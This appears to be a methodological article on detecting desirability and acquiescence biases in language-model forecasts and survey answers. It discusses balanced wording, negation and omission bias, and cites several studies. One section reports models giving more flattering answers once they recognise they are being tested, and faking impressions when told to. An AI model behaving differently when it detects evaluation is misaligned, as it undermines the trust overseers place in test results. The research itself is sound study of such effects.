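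Harris and colleagues instead compared how well two hypotheses predicted their data. Students saw a grid showing which hospital beds were infected and estimated the chance that they, or another student, would be put in one. At the three levels of risk, the data were 11, 8 and 6 times more likely if there was no difference between the two kinds of estimate than if people were optimistic about themselves. These ratios depend on how large an optimistic effect the tester expects, so the tester should state that expectation too.

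### Reading the pattern

The table below adds one more comparison for tests with a neutral condition. It takes the average of the friend's and the rival's complement gaps and subtracts the gap when the asker has no stake. The one-sided optimist adds 15 points to whatever the asker wants and nothing otherwise, so his gap is 15 points when the friend or the rival asks and zero when the asker has no stake. In the regression on friend and rival alone, half of his preference would wrongly appear as a yes-pull.

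A zero in the table means the tester has shown that the effect is negligible. The readings also assume that the evidence is the same under both wishes and that the blue-paper control, which draws attention to an outcome nobody wants, produces no shift.

| Desirability shift | Gap with no stake | Friend's gap minus rival's | Extra gap with a stake | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No sign of these biases, though answers may be compressed toward 50% |
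| 0 | not 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes-pull, trouble with "not" or a response to the verb, which β₀, β₃ and β₄ help to separate |
| 0 | any | not 0 | any | One message makes the model more agreeable than the other |
| 0 | any | 0 | positive | Having something at stake makes both outcomes seem likelier |
| positive | any | 0 | 0 | A symmetric preference for the wanted outcome |
| positive | any | 0 | positive | A one-sided preference that mainly raises the wanted outcome, or a symmetric one plus an effect of stakes |
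| positive | any | not 0 | 0 | A preference that acts mainly when the question names one particular side, or a symmetric one plus a more agreeable response to one message |
| negative | any | 0 | 0 | Pessimism about the wanted outcome, or caution |

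## Judging a published claim of desirability bias

Suppose a paper reports that a language model overestimates the probability of good outcomes by 7 points. A reader can often judge this claim using only the list of questions and the scoring formula.

### Five questions for the reader

1. Did the researchers ask about both outcomes, in separate conversations? If they asked only whether the student will pass, a yes-pull of 7 points could explain the whole result. Questions that name no outcome, such as Mayraz's request for a wheat price, don't have this problem.
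2. Did the good outcomes coincide with affirmative wording? The reader can take twenty questions from the appendix and count how many of the good outcomes contain a "not". If only two do, trouble with negation could pass for a preference.
3. Did the researchers vary the desirability of the same event? The reader should look for an event that some users want and others dread, with the same evidence in both prompts.
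4. Which readout did they use? A shift in yes/no answers doesn't establish a shift in written percentages.
5. Could the metric detect a consistent optimist? The reader can find out in a minute by putting invented answers through the published formula.

Here are three possible formulas, applied to forecasters whose evidence supports a 60% chance of the good outcome:

| Formula | Undistorted (60%, 40%) | Consistent optimist (75%, 25%) | Yes-leaner (68%, 48%) |
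|---|---|---|---|
| P(good) | 60 | 75 | 68 |
| P(good) + P(bad) − 100 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| P(good) − P(bad) | 20 | 50 | 20 |

The first formula flags both the optimist and the yes-leaner, and the complement gap, which OptimismBench uses, misses the optimist. Only the difference between the two answers flags the optimist alone, but the reader still has to know that the right value is 20. Establishing that takes an experiment that reverses which outcome is desired.

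A poor formula is the easiest of these faults to fix, because anyone with the raw answers can apply a better one, but reanalysis can't supply answers to questions the researchers never asked.

A claim that fails one of these tests may still be true, depending on how large the artifact is. Researchers in neighbouring fields have measured the size of such artifacts by asking balanced versions of questions that others had asked from one side only.

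### Partisans and welcome news

Surveys about conspiracy theories usually ask people whether they agree with a false statement, so anyone who tends to agree with statements will seem to hold false beliefs. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected in 2025), Hill and Roberts asked people in the United States and China 53 questions, each with two versions. For example, some respondents saw "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and others saw "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". Hill and Roberts randomized the version separately for each person and question. If wording made no difference, the share who accepted the first statement would equal the share who rejected the second.

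For 52 of the 53 questions, the original wording gave the higher estimate of belief. In one extreme case, 64% accepted that the FBI director had told Congress about new Clinton emails shortly before the 2016 election, but only 22% rejected the statement that he hadn't. The bias also appeared when respondents gave probabilities and when they earned money for accuracy, so asking for percentages doesn't always prevent it.

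The result closest to desirability bias concerns false news stories that suited a respondent's political side. Hill and Roberts scored agreement as 100, "don't know" as 50 and disagreement as 0. With the original wording, belief in the most widely reported false stories was 15.1 points higher when the story suited the respondent, but the difference was only 8.3 points with the reversed wording. Asking only the original questions would therefore have given an estimate almost twice as large as asking only the reversed ones.

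The two estimates differ because the tendency to agree depended on whether the news was welcome to the respondent. Changing the wording moved belief by less than a point for unwelcome stories and by 6.2 points for welcome ones. This resembles the invented model that became more agreeable when the student's friend was asking, although a preference that acts mainly on the statement people are shown would produce the same pattern. The 8.3 points also don't measure desire alone, since supporters of different parties follow different news.

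The paper's secondary finding that people with less education acquiesced more came from a data error. The survey company had coded 14 missing values for education as −3105. After Hill and Roberts corrected this, the relationship changed sign, and better-educated people seemed to acquiesce more. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, who had found the error, repeated the American experiment in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (2026) with 2,193 people from the original survey platform and 3,036 from a better one. The average bias was 14.7 points in the original data, 11.7 in the repeat on the same platform and 4.9 on the better platform, where the link with education also disappeared. Cruz et al. blame inattentive and dishonest respondents.

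Acquiescence appeared again in the replication, at about a third of its original size. Its strength depends on the respondent as well as the question, so a reader shouldn't accept a correction for yes-bias taken from a different model.

### When "no" also means doing nothing

Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by inaction over equal harm caused by action. In many moral dilemmas, answering "no" means doing nothing, so a respondent who simply tends to answer "no" appears to have an omission bias.

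Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared 285 Americans with several models on 22 dilemmas and found that the models preferred inaction more strongly than the people did. For a second study, with 474 people, they reworded the dilemmas so that choosing the same act meant answering "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you leave the meeting to help, and the other asks whether you stay in the meeting rather than help, so answering "no" to both is a contradiction.

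The omission bias remained after the rewording, but most of the models also showed a separate tendency to answer "no". A third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from Reddit, found both effects again. According to 404 Media, changing the wording made an average difference of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). So the original claim was right about the direction of the omission bias, but a test that used only one wording could have badly misjudged its size.

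The claim that models are altruistic changed more. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time when it required none. Someone who had used only dilemmas where altruism required no action would have reported almost perfect altruism. The average across both kinds of dilemma is about 75%, and the models' rate was roughly 25 points above that when altruism required no action and 25 points below it when it did.

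*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had strong omission and yes–no biases, while the version without post-training had neither, so post-training may have caused them. Readers should therefore be wary of any claim that post-training made a model more optimistic, unless the researchers measured the model's yes–no bias both before and after post-training.

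The problem also arises with newer models. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 218 pairs of dilemmas in *OMIT the Action*. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is "Will you stop your friend from euthanizing the deer?" Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias, because both favour inaction even though they lead to opposite outcomes. By this measure, the bias ranged from 6% of pairs for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B.

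But "no" means inaction in both questions, so a model biased toward the word "no" would get the same score. Lee and colleagues had selected dilemmas on which models playing different moral philosophers disagreed. The average rate was 30% on these dilemmas and 12% on the ones they had left out. Either bias should show most clearly on close calls, so this difference doesn't tell them apart. Adding a question such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where "yes" means doing nothing, would help separate them. Even then, as Huang found, a remaining lean toward "no" could come from the word itself, its position or a tendency to reject propositions.

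Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier conclusions about the models' moral judgments can't be upheld.

### Looking good and hoping for good news

A paper about optimistic forecasts may cite research on social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. This is different from desirability bias, which favours good news and so will raise a model's estimate of a startup's chance of survival. Social desirability bias may lower that estimate if it pushes the model to sound like a sober analyst.

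In the best-known study of social desirability in models, *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire and varied how many items appeared in each prompt. A single item gave a model little evidence that it was taking a personality test, but GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the test more than 90% of the time from five items. As the number rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's answers became more outgoing, conscientious, agreeable and open to experience, and less neurotic, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had a similar effect even with a single item.

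A tendency to agree more in longer prompts could have inflated GPT-4's scores on any trait where agreement is the flattering answer. Salecha and colleagues therefore compared a version with only positively coded items to one with only reverse-coded items, written using negations. Answers shifted by 1.15 standard deviations in the positive version and 0.54 in the reversed one. If acquiescence adds as much to one shift as it takes from the other, the shift without it is their average, about 0.85. So acquiescence may explain part of the result, but a substantial shift toward flattering answers remained when the items were reversed.

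Models newer than GPT-4 and its contemporaries still give flattering answers when asked to. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models answer as 50 invented people with known personalities, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. When the models rated statements one at a time, the second instruction shifted their answers strongly toward desirable traits. The shifts were much smaller when the models compared two equally flattering statements. Because the models were told to impress, this experiment measures how easily a questionnaire allows faking, not how much models fake on their own.

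Matching the two options for desirability makes sense in a personality test, where desirability is a nuisance, but in a test of desirability bias it would remove the effect that the researchers want to measure. If a study puts twenty forecasts into one prompt, the model may recognise that it is being tested and answer differently, which is another reason to put each forecast in a separate conversation.

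### Mixed wording and random wording

Researchers often try to cancel acquiescence by giving everyone the same questionnaire with a mix of positive and negative statements. Bloem and Rahman (2024), in *What I say depends on how you ask*, tested this remedy in a survey experiment with 3,931 people in Bangladesh, who were randomly assigned to two groups. One group judged six statements about mobile banking, three positive (such as "Mobile banking is trustworthy") and three negative (such as "Mobile banking is hard to use"). The other group judged the opposite of each statement, so it also had three of each.

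The positive wording produced more favourable answers for all six statements, by 7 to 21 percentage points. Because both groups saw a balanced mix of wordings, these effects nearly cancel in a simple average, where the groups differ by about 2 points. The effects still separate the groups on each statement, and they can also separate them on an index that gives some statements more weight than others. On one such index, the average attitude of household heads was slightly positive in the first group (+0.05) and clearly negative in the second (−0.33).

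Bloem and Rahman's experiment is strong evidence that wording changes the level of reported attitudes, but weak evidence that it changes how attitudes relate to other things. They overstate their result when they conclude that wording can change the size, the statistical significance and even the sign of an estimated relationship. The average among household heads changed sign, but the relationship between being a household head and disliking mobile banking is the difference between heads and everyone else. In their data, heads scored 0.24 lower than other people in the first group and 0.17 lower in the second. The sign is the same, and chance could easily explain the difference in size. Hill and Roberts have better evidence, from their partisans, that wording can change relationships.

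The recommendation to randomise the wording is still sound. With a fixed mix, everyone sees the same version of each statement, such as "hard to use", so the researcher can't tell how much of a low rating for ease of use comes from the wording. Randomly assigning the versions gives the researcher responses to both, which makes it possible to measure the effect of the wording and remove it.

A model study that looks balanced can have the same fault. Suppose half of the good outcomes contain a "not", but most of these are about health ("the illness does not return"), while the good outcomes in business are affirmative ("the startup survives"). A model that overrates every sentence with "not" by 6 points will seem more hopeful about health than about business. A tester can avoid this more easily than a survey researcher can, because she can ask the same model about every event in both wordings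 and doesn't need to randomise.

### "Will win" and "more likely to win"

Two studies of the same bias can disagree because one measured predictions and the other measured likelihood judgments. Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, showed 269 students most of a close basketball game between a red and a white team. A coin toss assigned each student a team, and the student would get a candy bar if that team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team was one point behind but had the ball. Some students then said which team they thought would win, and the others said which team was more likely to win. Both groups could answer only red or white.

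Of the students who made a prediction, 75.4% chose their own team, compared with 48.9% of those who judged likelihood. Guessing when forced to choose between two options can't explain this difference, since everyone had two options. Park and colleagues propose instead that people take a request for a prediction as an invitation to give a hunch, and in a separate study people did interpret it that way somewhat more often. The likelihood question also asked for the student's "best assessment", which might have encouraged caution. But when a further 53 students saw this phrase in the prediction question, 77.3% still predicted a win for their own team.

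Nearly all of the difference came from students assigned to the white team, which most people thought was in a slightly worse position. Among these students, 74.1% predicted a white win, but only 31.1% judged it more likely. Students assigned to the red team mostly chose red whichever question they answered. A study that makes only the favourite desirable could therefore miss the bias, so it is worth checking that the less likely outcome was sometimes the desirable one.

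The small measured effect on likelihood judgments does not rule out a real effect. With about 67 students in each of the four groups, the estimate has a margin of error of about ±16 percentage points. A two-option answer also misses any shift too small to change which team seems more likely.

Suppose one paper finds that a model answers "yes, it will survive" more often to hopeful founders, and another finds no shift in the model's percentage forecasts. Both findings can be true, and neither paper is a failed replication of the other. Comparing them would require asking the same model both kinds of question about the same startups.

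### Do reversed questions add errors of their own?

The main objection to balancing is that reversed questions are harder. Someone who overlooks a "not" gives the opposite of the answer they intended. Salecha and colleagues note that reverse-coded items tend to form a separate statistical group from positive ones, which suggests the two may not measure quite the same thing.

If GPT-4 had overlooked the negation in about 27% of the reversed items and had no acquiescence, the shift would have fallen from 1.15 to about 0.54, because each misread item cancels a correctly read one. The true shift would then be 1.15, and the average of 0.85 would be too low. The reversal shows that the flattering answers don't depend on agreeing with the items, but it can't establish the exact size of the shift.

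Overlooked negations don't explain the results of Hill and Roberts. Suppose 20% of people believe a false rumour and 10% of readers overlook the "not" in the reversed version. Answers from careful readers give an estimate of 20%, but those from careless readers give 80%, because most of them reject what they take to be the original rumour. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26%, so carelessness makes a rare belief look more common in the reversed version, whereas Hill and Roberts found the opposite. They also found that the versions differed by an average of 8.9 points for the 35 questions with the clearest negations and 7.3 for the others, so unclear wording doesn't seem to have caused the difference.

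Survey researchers also answer the objection by showing both statements together and asking which is more likely to be true. Cruz and colleagues prefer this in most cases, and recommend randomising the wording if an agree–disagree question is unavoidable. Hill and Roberts tried a similar multiple-choice format and found no evidence that it was better. With this format, a model doesn't have to agree with anything, but the tester still has to swap the order of the options and gets a choice instead of a percentage.

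Leaving out the reversed questions would avoid the confusion, but the acquiescence would remain, with no way to measure it. Confusion is also less harmful than it sounds in an experiment that reverses the wish. If a model reads "does not pass" as "passes" in a quarter of its conversations, equally often for the friend and the rival, the estimated desirability shift is three quarters of the true one. A real shift of 4 points would appear as 3, and a model with no preference would still score zero.
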